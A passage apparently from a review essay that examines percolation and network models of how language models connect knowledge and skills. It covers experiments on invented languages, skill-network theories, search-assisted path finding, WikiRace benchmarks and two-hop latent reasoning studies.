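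This is a success for the model, since a general account of networks need not have predicted the right exponent. But the test isn't very precise. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the predicted delay is only a factor of 1.6. Lubana et al. found it hard to define the start of the bend automatically, so they mostly judged the alignment from plots, and they sometimes rescaled the vertical axis as well. For one measure, the average probability of a valid property, they put the best exponent for the curves as a whole between 0.5 and 1.0, although 0.5 lined up the bends better.

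Other mechanisms would give similar results. The square root assumes unlimited rounds of inference. With only one round, an entity can reach most of its class when L is about (EK)^(2/3), which would delay the bend by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6. The two could easily be indistinguishable in plots of noisy curves. The threshold for detecting groups in a network also scales in the same way as the connectivity threshold, as noted in the preprint. The model may therefore be sorting words into classes by their overall patterns of use, without following paths from one word to another.

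### The network connects long before the model improves

A larger problem is that the property score starts to climb long after the threshold. By the paper's own figures, each class passes its threshold near step 130, when the model has barely begun to write grammatical sentences, and by step 1,400 the giant component contains 89% of the properties. The score doesn't start to climb until around step 10,000, when the model has seen about 18,000 different pairs in each class, over 40 times the threshold. The scaling test shows that the bend moves as √K, but not that it happens at the threshold.

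The model may need to see a pair more than once to form a usable link. If it needs to see each pair four times, as in the estimate of what it could memorize, each class would reach 400 usable links at around step 7,300, which is about right. This change would fix the simple model's timing but make its exponent wrong. Pairs seen four times accumulate slowly at first and then much faster, so the predicted exponent would rise from 0.5, which is right, to about 0.85.

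The model's score also climbs more slowly than a giant component grows. Increasing the number of links from 400 to 4,000 raises the share of connected properties from zero to 89%, while increasing training from 10,000 to 100,000 steps raises the model's score from about 15% to 30 or 35%. A model that had fully learned the classes would score close to 100%.

The delay may have come from how the model used the earlier words in a sentence. Lubana et al. recorded which of these words it drew on when choosing each new one. Until about step 30,000, it gave little attention to the subject of a sentence when choosing a property, and after that it gave much more. A model that makes little use of the subject gains little from data that link a lawyer to stoicism.

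Competition between mechanisms inside a model can produce a threshold in the training data even without a network of links. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that models end up memorizing below a critical level of data diversity and switch abruptly to a solution that generalizes above it. It attributes the threshold to two sets of components, one for memorizing and one for generalizing, which develop in parallel and both contribute to the model's predictions.

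### Knowing which words fit, and using it

When unscrambling sentences about properties, the model began to improve at a point proportional to K to the power 1.5 instead of 0.5. A separate method, which fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where they met, gave an exponent of 1.4. When Lubana et al. doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They had no explanation for either value, but suggested that the model also has to learn a mechanism for unscrambling, which takes longer in a more complex language.

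Between the smallest and largest languages, the point where the property score starts to improve moves by a factor of 1.6, while the point where unscrambling starts to improve moves by a factor of 4.2. The gap between learning which words fit together and using that knowledge therefore grows as the language gets richer.

The same pattern appears within the unscrambling task. Lubana et al. measured how highly the model ranked the correct property among all possible properties, and this ranking began to improve on the schedule the network model predicted. Accuracy on the task improved later, with the exponent of 1.5. A test of the underlying knowledge would have given advance warning of the ability, but the network threshold could not have predicted how far in advance.

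### The links are not facts

A link in this network means that one word can describe another, whereas the links in a two-hop question like the one about Rod Laver are facts that together lead to a true answer. The path from lawyer to walk to man to stoic shows only that "stoic lawyer" is an acceptable phrase, not whether any particular lawyer is stoic.

The training text pairs each entity with only 15% of its class's properties, but the evaluators count the other 85% as correct too. The experiment therefore rewards a model for assuming that an entity can have any property of its class. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of things words refer to, but it would often produce wrong facts about individuals. For example, a model that did the same with tennis players might conclude that they could all be Australian.

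The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the connectivity hypothesis's first claim, that knowledge becomes connected at a threshold. Here, the model's evidence about word classes may be what crosses the threshold. A chain of facts, or a set of skills that join together as in theories of skill networks, could behave quite differently.

The 2024 workshop paper called its network account a "qualitative theory", and the ICLR version still describes "a strong qualitative match". Lubana et al. said they mainly aimed to connect AI research with other fields that study emergence. They suggested testing the idea next on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training.

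### Attempts to go further

No study seems to have repeated the scaling test on natural language. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) comes close to the proposed next step by predicting when induction heads, the components behind the ability that Howe forecast, appear during training on text. Their timing didn't depend on model size, though the paper leaves open whether this holds for other abilities. The prediction doesn't rely on a connectivity threshold.

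The closest look at connectivity in full-sized models, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026), measures a different kind of connectivity. Hu built a network from the vocabulary of each of six open models with about 7 to 21 billion parameters, linking two tokens if the model's internal representations of them were similar enough. The models had already finished training, but Hu could watch each network become connected by lowering the required similarity, which added links.

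These networks needed many more links per token than a random graph to form a large cluster. At a mean degree of 1, the largest cluster had between 0.6% and 5% of the tokens. It reached half of them only at a mean degree of about 6 to 11, compared with 1.4 in a random graph. Between 26 and 42% of the links were trivial, joining tokens that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. Almost all the biggest hubs were punctuation marks.

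Hu also checked whether models follow these links as they write, and found that they rarely do. Depending on the model, between 0.07% and 9.1% of pairs of consecutive tokens were neighbours in the network, and in five of the six models the share was lower than when Hu shuffled the same tokens into random order. So a network measured inside a model may have little to do with the sequence of tokens the model produces, and finding a giant component in such a network would not by itself be evidence of a new ability.

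*Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (Ma, 2026) keeps the two-sided network but replaces language with a simple rule about strings of 11 bits. At each position, the model must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Ma splits each string into its first 5 bits and its last 6, which gives 32 possible beginnings and 64 possible endings. Each training example links a beginning to an ending. The examples contain enough information to determine the rule once they connect every beginning and ending into one cluster, which is a stricter condition than having a giant component.

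Ma started with models trained on 64 strings. In simulations, adding about 205 new strings at random gave an even chance of connecting the whole network of examples. For the main experiment, Ma added 1,216, far more than enough to connect it. After 25 further training updates, the models got only 1.5% of the added strings completely right, and 1.6% of the strings they had never seen. Both scores improved together later, after the models had reorganised internally, even though the network had not changed.

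Models trained on connected data could also lose what they had learned. In a separate set of 30 longer runs, 24 models learned the rule and then partly lost it while training on the same examples. At least 20 of the 24 later recovered.

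## Mathematical models in which skills join into a network

The links in Lubana et al.'s invented language represent only which words fit together. A dangerous task is more likely to need several skills at once, so a network of skills is closer to what worries people about the connectivity hypothesis. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Anuj Nayak and Lav Varshney, gives the most detailed theory of such a network, which leads to the random graph and its threshold. Other theories start from nearly the same assumptions but predict a bigger jump or no threshold.

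### From texts to linked skills

The theory has three layers: texts, concepts and skills. In the worked example, a text contains about six concepts. A language model can learn a concept from a text only if it already knows all the other concepts in that text. It starts with texts that contain a single concept, and each concept it learns leaves fewer unknown concepts in the other texts that contain it. Engineers use the same procedure to restore missing symbols in a damaged message, so Nayak and Varshney could use results from coding theory.

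The number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of parameters, with 200,000 parameters per concept in the example. From this, Nayak and Varshney prove that a developer with a fixed computing budget should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, as DeepMind had already found by experiment with Chinchilla. Their comparison of the theory with Chinchilla's published figures is a fairly weak test, because they could choose the number of parameters per concept and of tokens per text, and because it involves only the bottom two layers.

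Skills form the top layer. The example has 100 levels of difficulty with 1,000 skills each. A skill needs at least one learned concept plus a few prerequisite skills from the level below. A link joins two skills on the same level if the model has the prerequisites for both and enough different pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts. The required number of pairs rises from 1 at the lowest level to about 1,100 at the highest.

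The last step is to assume transitivity, which means that if a model can combine skill A with skill B, and B with C, it can also combine A with C, even if no training text contained both. Under this assumption, the model can combine any two skills connected by a path, however long.

### A task that needs five skills

Nayak and Varshney treat each level as a random graph, so the mean degree determines the share g of skills in the giant component. A task that needs m skills succeeds if all m are in the giant component, which has probability g^m. This is a lower bound on the probability of success, because the skills could also all be in the same smaller cluster.

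| Mean degree | Share of skills in the giant component, g | Tasks needing 2 skills | Tasks needing 5 skills | Tasks needing 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% | 54% |

Five-skill tasks are still almost impossible just above the threshold. They reach a 50% chance of success only at a mean degree of about 2.35, and ten-skill tasks at about 2.9. Long tasks therefore become possible in principle at the threshold, but a model is unlikely to complete them until the mean degree is well above it.

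The formula also has the same form as the compounding curve, with g in place of the success rate per step, so a steep rise on five-skill tasks would fit either explanation. The network theory differs in predicting that, below the threshold, a model could have every skill and still fail to combine almost any two that it hadn't seen together. If the theory is right, random pairs would also make an easy early test, since a model that can combine 34% of them should manage 7% of five-skill tasks, and one that can combine 63% should manage 32%.

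### Where the steepness comes from

In Nayak and Varshney's plots, accuracy on a task from a single level rises almost vertically as the model grows, much more steeply than it would from a giant component alone. This is probably mainly because the rule for forming links is itself a threshold.

Suppose that two skills link once they share 1,000 concept pairs, that their prerequisites are in place, and that concept pairs fall on the skills at random. With 1,000 skills, the mean degree is 1 when two skills share about 905 concept pairs on average, and 3 when they share about 915. That increase of about 1% would raise success on five-skill tasks from near zero to 74%. If one shared pair were enough for a link, the average number of shared pairs would have to triple to produce the same change.

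This depends on all combinations of skills being about equally common in the training text. In reality, some combinations appear very often and others hardly ever, so links would form over a much wider range of model sizes and the curve would be gentler.

### Plateaus and repeated rises

Higher levels become connected later, because they need more shared concept pairs and because they depend on the levels below. If two skills have three prerequisites each, all six must be in the giant component of the lower level. When that component holds 80% of that level's skills, the chance of this is only 26%.

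A benchmark usually mixes questions of different difficulty, so its overall score is a weighted average of many of these curves. Nayak and Varshney show that if the difficulty levels cluster around one value, the average is a single smooth rise. They also try a benchmark with 40% of its questions around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95. The score climbs to about 40%, levels off, climbs to about 80%, levels off again, and then approaches 100%. They conclude that a plateau may be a sign that more sudden gains are coming.

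That conclusion is hard to test because anyone who can choose how a benchmark's questions are spread over 100 levels can reproduce almost any rising curve, including one that levels off and never rises again. The curves are numerical illustrations, not results from trained models. A follow-up paper, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), compares them with published benchmark results that have similar shapes, but the similarity is weak evidence because the theory can fit so many curves. Still, if the theory is even roughly right, a long plateau on a dangerous task would be little reassurance.

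### A cascade of learning

The idea of learning one unknown item at a time comes from *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024). In this theory, a learner picks up a skill from a text if it is the only skill in the text that the learner lacks. The key quantity is the number of training texts per skill, and there is no separate layer of concepts.

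When texts typically require several skills, a beginner can learn from few of them. Adding more texts makes little difference until there are enough easy ones to start a cascade, in which each new skill allows the learner to learn from further texts. Solving their equation for the point where the cascade starts gives the following.

| Average skills per text | Texts per skill at the jump | Share of skills learned, just before and after | Share of new texts not understood, just before and after |
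|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% → 90% | 80% → 26% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 30% → 99.7% | 94% → 1% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% → nearly 100% | 98% → almost 0 |

This is a true jump, unlike the growth of a giant component. If texts need fewer than about 2.7 skills on average, the jump disappears and learning only speeds up and slows down.

Liao and colleagues model the connections between skills separately, linking two learned skills if they appear in the same text. With one skill per text on average, learning is gradual, and a giant component forms at about 1.5 texts per skill. With five skills per text, the cascade brings nearly all skills into the giant component as soon as the learner acquires them. In that case, ability and connectivity would rise suddenly at the same time, but the rise in connectivity would not cause the rise in ability.

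A learner needs far fewer texts if it can pick up two unknown skills from a text instead of one. When texts require four skills on average, this moves the jump from about 1.5 texts per skill to about 0.5. With one text per skill, a learner that can pick up only one from a text would end up with about 11% of the skills, and a learner that can pick up two would end up with 98%. A better training method could therefore set off the jump with no new data.

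Nayak and Varshney object that this theory ties emergence to the ratio of texts to skills and leaves out model size. In their own theory, texts and concepts grow roughly in proportion, so the ratio stays about constant and the transition has to come from the links between skills.

Liao and colleagues checked their calculations only on simulated random graphs with 20,000 points and trained no language models. The calculated size of the giant component matched the simulations well except when texts had only one or two skills on average, where their assumption that skills are learned independently breaks down.

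### Growth without a threshold

Both theories build on *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), which reached a different conclusion. In that theory too, a reader needs a random set of skills to understand each text. One of its examples is a sentence about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To know who "they" are, a reader needs to understand pronouns, cause and effect, and how councils and demonstrations work.

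Arora and Goyal measure a model's competence at a skill as the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as the share on texts that need both. They assume the known scaling laws rather than describing how the model learns. Under these laws, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the model's avoidable prediction error. They then ask how widely the remaining mistakes could be spread over the skills.

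The argument extends from single skills to pairs by joining texts. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. If two texts are joined at random, up to 20% of the joined texts will contain a mistake. A tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate, which brings this back to 10%. The joined texts need twice as many skills, which can be treated as pairs, so the guarantee that held for single skills before the scale-up now holds for pairs. A second tenfold increase extends it to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight. Sets of five would need about 200 times the original scale.

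Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence", and it has no phase transition. Their account differs from Nayak and Varshney's largely in what counts as combining skills. If competence is a success rate, it can improve a little at a time, but if a combination is available only when a path exists, many combinations can become available together. Arora and Goyal's results are also lower bounds, so a faster rise in actual performance would not contradict them.

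Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested real chatbots with *Skill-Mix*, which Arora and Goyal helped to design. The test picks several skills at random from a list and asks a chatbot to write a text that uses all of them. Even a list of 100 skills has about 75 million sets of five, so most sets are unlikely to appear in any training text. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it was combining skills in new ways. All of these theories allow for such combinations, and the result can't show whether the ability came gradually or at a threshold, because nobody knows how many links GPT-4's skills had.

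### If A goes with B and B goes with C

Nayak and Varshney assume without testing that if one skill can be combined with each of two others, those two can also be combined with each other. This assumption, called transitivity, lets a sparse network of skills produce a large set of new abilities. It doesn't hold for people, who may be able to talk while driving and talk while cooking but can't safely cook while driving.

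The share of skill pairs a model can combine depends heavily on how many links transitivity extends across. In a network of 1,000 skills with a mean degree of 3, two skills in the giant component are typically about six links apart. With unlimited transitivity, a model could combine 88% of pairs. If it could combine only skills linked directly or through one other skill, the share would fall to about 1%. Under that limit, reaching half of all pairs would take about 26 links per skill, far above the threshold of 1 at which a giant component forms.

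Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment in *ALPINE*, although its points are places on an abstract map, not skills. They trained transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, on routes through the map. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a valid route between them. The model then had to write a route for a new start and destination. Accuracy was high overall but dropped significantly when the only way to reach the destination was to join pieces of different training routes.

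Their mathematical analysis explains why. A single-layer transformer is large enough to store which places lead to which destinations for the whole map. But in a simplified version of this transformer, training raises the score of a next step only if that step appeared on a route to the same destination, and lowers it otherwise, even if the step would lead there. If the training data has routes from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, the model learns to avoid the first step it needs for that missing route.

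*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much evidence a link needs. Chang and colleagues trained small models on a made-up function of three symbols, in which the first two together determine a hidden middle value. A model can treat two pairs of symbols as interchangeable if they always give the same answers when followed by the same third symbol. The researchers drew a network of all possible inputs, linked by these substitutions, and worked out which test questions a chain of substitutions could connect to a training example.

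On questions with no connection, the models did no better than chance. If one shared context counted as enough evidence for a substitution, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every question that used only familiar parts. But models trained on twice as many examples still learned slowly, or hardly at all, when only one context supported each substitution, and did much better when many did. This supports Nayak and Varshney's rule that skills must occur together many times before a link forms. It also shows that a path can exist in the data well before a model can use it, as in Ma's experiment with strings of bits.

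Results vary widely with the task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that models answering without intermediate steps got 70 to 100% of new combinations right in some settings and almost none in others, even when only two functions were involved. The difference came from whether the training and test sets contained combinations equivalent to each other. A single rule for all skills, such as transitivity, seems unlikely to fit these results.

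A model that writes out its reasoning steps could use longer paths through the network of skills. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe reasoning as a walk through this kind of network, in which the model has to use the required skills in the right order. The simplified version they analyse links every skill to every other, so it has no connectivity threshold, and success depends on how often the model picks the right next skill.

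Suppose a task needs five skills out of 100 relevant ones, and a model applies a skill successfully 80% of the time. If the model chooses skills at random, it needs 625 steps on average. If it picks the right skill half of the time and otherwise chooses at random, it needs about 12. With a limit of 100 steps, a model using the first method would almost always fail and one using the second would almost always succeed, although both have the same skills and network. The calculation assumes that mistakes never undo earlier progress, so it overstates how well long chains of reasoning work.

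### A threshold in the data, but smooth learning curves

Percolation can also describe the training data itself, in which case it implies smooth progress. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats possible inputs as points in a network and links two neighbouring inputs if the same function can handle both. Each cluster is then a kind of task that a model can learn as a unit. When there are few links, the data consists of many small unrelated tasks, and above the threshold one huge cluster dominates.

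Brill argues that useful training data is probably close to the threshold. Far below it, there is little to generalize from, and far above it, everything depends on too many things at once to be learned efficiently. At the threshold, the clusters come in all sizes, and the cluster with rank k has a size proportional to 1/k². If a model learns clusters quickly and starts with the largest, the error that remains after n clusters is proportional to

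1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + ... ≈ 1/n.

Doubling the number of clusters learned halves the error at every scale, so the mathematics of percolation predicts smooth overall learning curves. The number of links is a fixed property of the data in this model, so the data does not cross the threshold during training. Error also falls smoothly when the data is above the threshold, though at a different rate.

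Brill tested the predicted curves on simulated clusters, using a simple method that predicts each value from the nearest known point, and the results matched the curves well. Real language models fit less well. The theory predicts that error falls with the amount of data to the power 0.5, while two analyses of Chinchilla put the exponent at 0.28 and 0.37. Brill suggests that language models could still learn more efficiently, but the theory may also be wrong about language.

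Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, trained neural networks on data of this kind, with up to 2 million points. They found that the hidden variables behind the data could be read from a network's internal activity. They didn't measure learning curves, and they note that their data leaves out composition. They suggest that data above the threshold, where clusters can contain loops, might be a way to include it.

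A model's overall error can also fall smoothly while it learns individual skills suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) treat the overall error as a sum over many units that the model learns separately. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) calculates how such a sum behaves and compares the result with a trained two-layer network. Each skill appeared along its own S-shaped curve, and the theory matched the timing with a single fitted parameter. The theory's overall error followed a smooth scaling law. In Brill's version, the cluster ranked 100th contributes only a ten-thousandth as much to the error as the largest one, so a model could learn a rare and dangerous skill abruptly with almost no effect on its training loss.

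## A model that can look up the facts it lacks

The networks so far contain only what a model has learned, so a missing link stays missing. Many AI systems can now search the web or query a database as they work, and a single search may fill the gap. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of searches needed grows with the size of the network until what the model already knows passes a connectivity threshold, after which a handful is enough.

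### The true network and the known part

The theory uses two networks with the same n points. The true network has every correct link, and the known network has only the links the model learned in training. The task is to find a path between two points, s and t. In one of the paper's examples, the facts that Alice likes pizza and that pizza is Italian form a path from Alice to Italian food.

The model can follow links it already knows without a lookup. To find other links, it picks a point, and the lookup returns one of that point's true neighbours at random. The randomness represents a search engine whose results the model can't predict.

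In the main results, the true network is a random graph dense enough to connect all its points, which means about 21 links per point in a network of a million points. Each true link is equally likely to be in the model's known network, so that network is also a random graph. It reaches its threshold of one link per point when it contains only about 5% of the true links.

### Searching from both ends

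Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the model knows no links. It can search outward from both s and t until the same point turns up on both sides. This resembles the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because they form 253 pairs. If the model does q lookups on each side, it gets q² pairs of points, and each pair matches with a probability of about one in a million. A match becomes likely at around q = 1,000, the square root of n. Blum and colleagues prove that for any method restricted to links it has seen, the number of lookups must grow at least as fast as the square root of n, even if the true network links every point to every other.

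Small known clusters help a little, because each lookup adds a whole cluster to the search. If the known network has mean degree c < 1, the cluster around a random point has on average 1 + c + c² + ... = 1/(1 − c) points. A match becomes likely when q² is about n(1 − c), so the q required still grows with n.

Once the known network has a giant component, each search only has to reach some point in it, rather than the same point as the other search, because known links complete the path. If the giant component holds a share g of all points, a random neighbour is in it with probability g. Each search then takes about 1/g lookups on average, or 2/g for both, however large the network is.

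The table applies these arguments to a million points, ignoring smaller corrections.

| Mean degree of the known network | Rough number of lookups needed | Pairs joined with no lookups | Pairs joined within 100 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | almost 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 630 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 3% | nearly all |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 34% | nearly all |
| 2 | 2.5 | 63% | nearly all |

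A limited number of lookups makes the threshold much sharper. With 100 lookups, the share of pairs the model can join rises from 2.5% to nearly 100% as the mean degree increases from 0.9 to 1.1. With 10,000 lookups the threshold disappears, because even a model that knew no links would nearly always find a path.

Lookups also help with tasks that need many ingredients. Joining M points through the giant component takes about M/g lookups. At a mean degree of 2, joining ten points takes about 13 lookups, and the chance of success without lookups is 10%.

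The proofs leave a gap around the threshold. The lower bound covers known networks with a mean degree below 1, and it holds even for a stronger lookup that returns every true link leading out of a point's known cluster. But it falls short of √n by logarithmic factors, which at a million points are larger than √n, so the bound is only informative for much bigger networks. The proof for the other side of the threshold uses constants that require over 450 known links per point. The simple argument above should work for most pairs at a far lower density, but the theorem doesn't establish that the number of lookups needed drops right at a mean degree of 1.

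### One missing link in a million

A model can know almost everything and still need a huge number of lookups. Blum and colleagues show this with a network of two stars, each with half the points. In each star, a central point links to every other point (the leaves), and the leaves have no links to each other. The model knows every link in the network except one, which joins a random leaf of one star to a random leaf of the other.

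With a million points, the model knows 999,998 of the 999,999 links. If s and t are in the same star, it needs no lookups. If they are in different stars, every path uses the hidden link, and nothing the model knows indicates which leaf has it, so the best strategy is to try the leaves of one star one by one. This takes about 250,000 lookups on average, even if no lookup is wasted on a link the model already knows.

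A giant component isn't enough to keep the number of lookups small either, since each star is a known cluster with half of all points. Blum and colleagues require one known cluster that receives at least a fixed share of every point's true links. The giant component of a random graph meets this condition because true links run everywhere, but neither star does because almost no links lead from one to the other.

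The condition can hold even if the model knows no links between fields. Blum and colleagues divide a random graph into a fixed number of groups and hide every link between groups. The model still needs only a few lookups if it knows enough links within the largest group, because the true network has plenty of links between groups and random lookups soon find one. A model that had learned chemistry and biology separately could therefore connect them easily if the true links between them were common, but not if there was only one.

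The two-star result depends heavily on the lookup being random. A search engine that could answer "what connects these two fields?" might find the hidden link immediately, for example in a review article.

### When lookups are cheap

A model with search tools can follow any path in the true network if it can make enough lookups, so the threshold concerns how much work it takes to complete a chain of facts, not whether the model can complete it. The same is true of a model that gets its missing facts from documents supplied at run time or from a person.

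A thousand lookups can be very cheap. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions using a copy of Wikidata, a public database. The copy held about 48 million entities and 262 million facts. When gpt-6-luna, a commercial model, requested lookups directly, it made an average of 13 per multi-hop question and got 9 of 50 questions right. When it could write code to do the lookups, it made an average of 15,575 per question and got 19 right. Over the whole test, which also included simpler questions, the average cost per question was 1.3 cents with code and half a cent without.

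The square root of 48 million is about 6,900, so the model was already making more than twice that many lookups per question. On a database like this, needing a number of lookups that grows with √n would be little protection. But more lookups don't explain all of the improvement. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, got 28 questions right with only 620 lookups per question. Writing code also let both models store results outside their prompts and read only the parts they needed.

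Other lookups take far more resources. Reading a long technical document takes more computing power than fetching a database entry, and if the missing fact has to come from a laboratory experiment, a thousand attempts may be impractical. A model could therefore be well past the point where it can complete chains with database searches and still be unable to complete those that need experiments.

### Long chains and false facts

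The theory counts lookups but doesn't count reasoning over known links, which omits a lot of work just above the threshold. At a mean degree of 1.2, about six lookups are enough to connect s and t in a network of a million points, but the path is typically around 75 links long.

Long paths are also a problem if some of the known links are false. Blum and colleagues consider a model that proposes paths and a verifier that checks whether each link is real. If each link is correct with probability r, finding a valid path of k links takes on the order of k/r^k checks, because a single false link invalidates the whole path. A path of 75 links takes about 160 checks if 99% of the links are correct and 3,500 if 95% are. A path of five links takes only five or six in either case. A few false facts could therefore make a barely connected network almost useless while doing little harm to a dense one.

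### Real lookups are not random

Wikipedia offers a rough test of how much a search can improve on random guessing. In the game WikiRace, players try to get from one page to another by clicking links. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025) compares strategies over only ten games on a network of about 100,000 pages. Random clicking took 958 clicks on average, counting one failed game as 5,000, or about 510 without that game. Using a small language model to choose the unvisited page whose title was closest in meaning to the target's took 155, so comparing titles alone saved most of the clicks. A human expert took 45, and the shortest paths averaged 12.4 links.

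This guidance is a kind of prior knowledge that Blum and colleagues' theory leaves out. A model may lack the link between two pages but still predict well where to look for it. In the theory, knowledge consists only of links, so a model with none would have to search blindly.

Larger models can still get lost in a network where every page is reachable from every other. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, gave models 30 clicks to get from one page to another in such a network, which had 549,232 pages. Gemini 3.1, the best model they tested, won 96% of games with a shortest path of three or four links, but only 29% of those with seven or eight. In the games they inspected, its predecessor, Gemini 3, often went back and forth between the same pages, even after writing in its reasoning that it was stuck.

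Ziomek and colleagues also tested how well models could tell whether one page linked to another. Among models without special training in reasoning, this knowledge predicted success fairly well. Reasoning models with similar knowledge had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher. This advantage would not show up in a measure of which links a model knows.

Better search tools can also reduce the number of lookups a model needs. *Agentic-R* (2026) reports that a retriever trained specifically for AI agents reduced the number of searches, compared with an earlier retriever, by about 10% on one set of questions and 15% on another. These reductions are small compared with the difference between 600 lookups and 11.

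### Search with and without prior knowledge

Blum and colleagues ran no experiments. They suggest varying how much of a model's training text comes from a specialised field, such as medicine or law, and testing how this affects retrieval. That would change the known network directly, but no study seems to have done it in a way that could reveal a threshold.

The closest evidence comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which compares search agents on two sets of difficult questions. BrowseComp, the older set, uses facts that models may have seen in training. Every question in the new set depends on at least one obscure fact published in the 90 days before its creation. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the older questions and 31% of the new ones.

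Without search tools, all eleven models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, a drop of 14 to 36 percentage points per model. On BrowseComp, the models had answered many questions after very few searches, apparently because they already suspected the answer and only had to confirm it. On the new questions, most of these quick successes disappeared, and the models typically searched for longer.

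This fits the idea that prior knowledge makes search easier, and that a model without it can still succeed. But two sets of questions can't show a threshold. A score without search measures whether a model can produce the final answer, not how many of the links it knows. The new questions also include older clues that the model may recognise. Scores without search vary greatly between tests. According to *DeepStress* (2026), gpt-5-mini answered 69% of questions without searching in HotpotQA, a popular multi-hop test, but only 2% in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

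Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows that an unhelpful search can lead models away from answers they could have given from memory. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answers from BrowseComp-Plus and let six models search what was left. On average, the models gave the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 6.2% of questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool.

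## Training models on facts that never appear together

Blum and colleagues' theory of lookups, like most network models of knowledge, assumes that a model can follow any link it already knows. Researchers can test this by training a model on two linked facts that never appear together, then asking a question that requires both. Without chain of thought, the model usually fails, even when it knows each fact perfectly. So a model's facts can form a connected network even if the model can't follow the links without chain of thought.

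### Where was Russ's spouse born?

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses 693 invented triplets, each containing a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity. Because the people are invented, a model has to combine the two facts, whereas it might already have read the answer to such a question about real people.

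The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished models further. For 450 of the triplets, the training examples covered the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the examples covered only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

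On those 243 triplets, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, all four did no better than chance. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct answers stayed about as high as on randomly shuffled answers, so harsh scoring wasn't hiding gradual progress.

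Two attempted repairs failed. One was meant to make the model store the facts in the right order. A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training stored each fact in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, so the wrong order alone couldn't explain a score at chance. Balesni and colleagues nevertheless tried to enforce the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces. The model still couldn't answer directly.

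They also added a training signal that pushed the model to represent Hay internally once it had read the words for "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on the test questions.

### When models do succeed

Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions directly if both facts had always appeared in the same training document. These answers may not involve composition, because a model that sees Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to associate Russ with Showing without combining the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two facts, and it dropped to chance with ten couples, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

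The model also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with facts about ten other couples. With both facts in the prompt, it didn't have to retrieve anything from memory.

The most informative success came from combining a new fact with one the model had learned in its original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the bridge entity (in this example, Scala). No text could have connected a fictional person with the creator of Scala, so the result shows that models can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps,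 though unreliably.

The researchers suggest that the model fails because the bridge entity has two roles. The fact about who Russ married trains the model to output "Hay", while the fact about where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. Nothing forces the model to represent Hay the same way in both roles. Chain of thought avoids the problem because once the model has written "Hay", the word becomes part of its input.

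This experiment tests whether a model can use a path. It cannot be used to find a connectivity threshold, because the invented facts contain no path longer than two links.

### Writing a fact so that the model can use it

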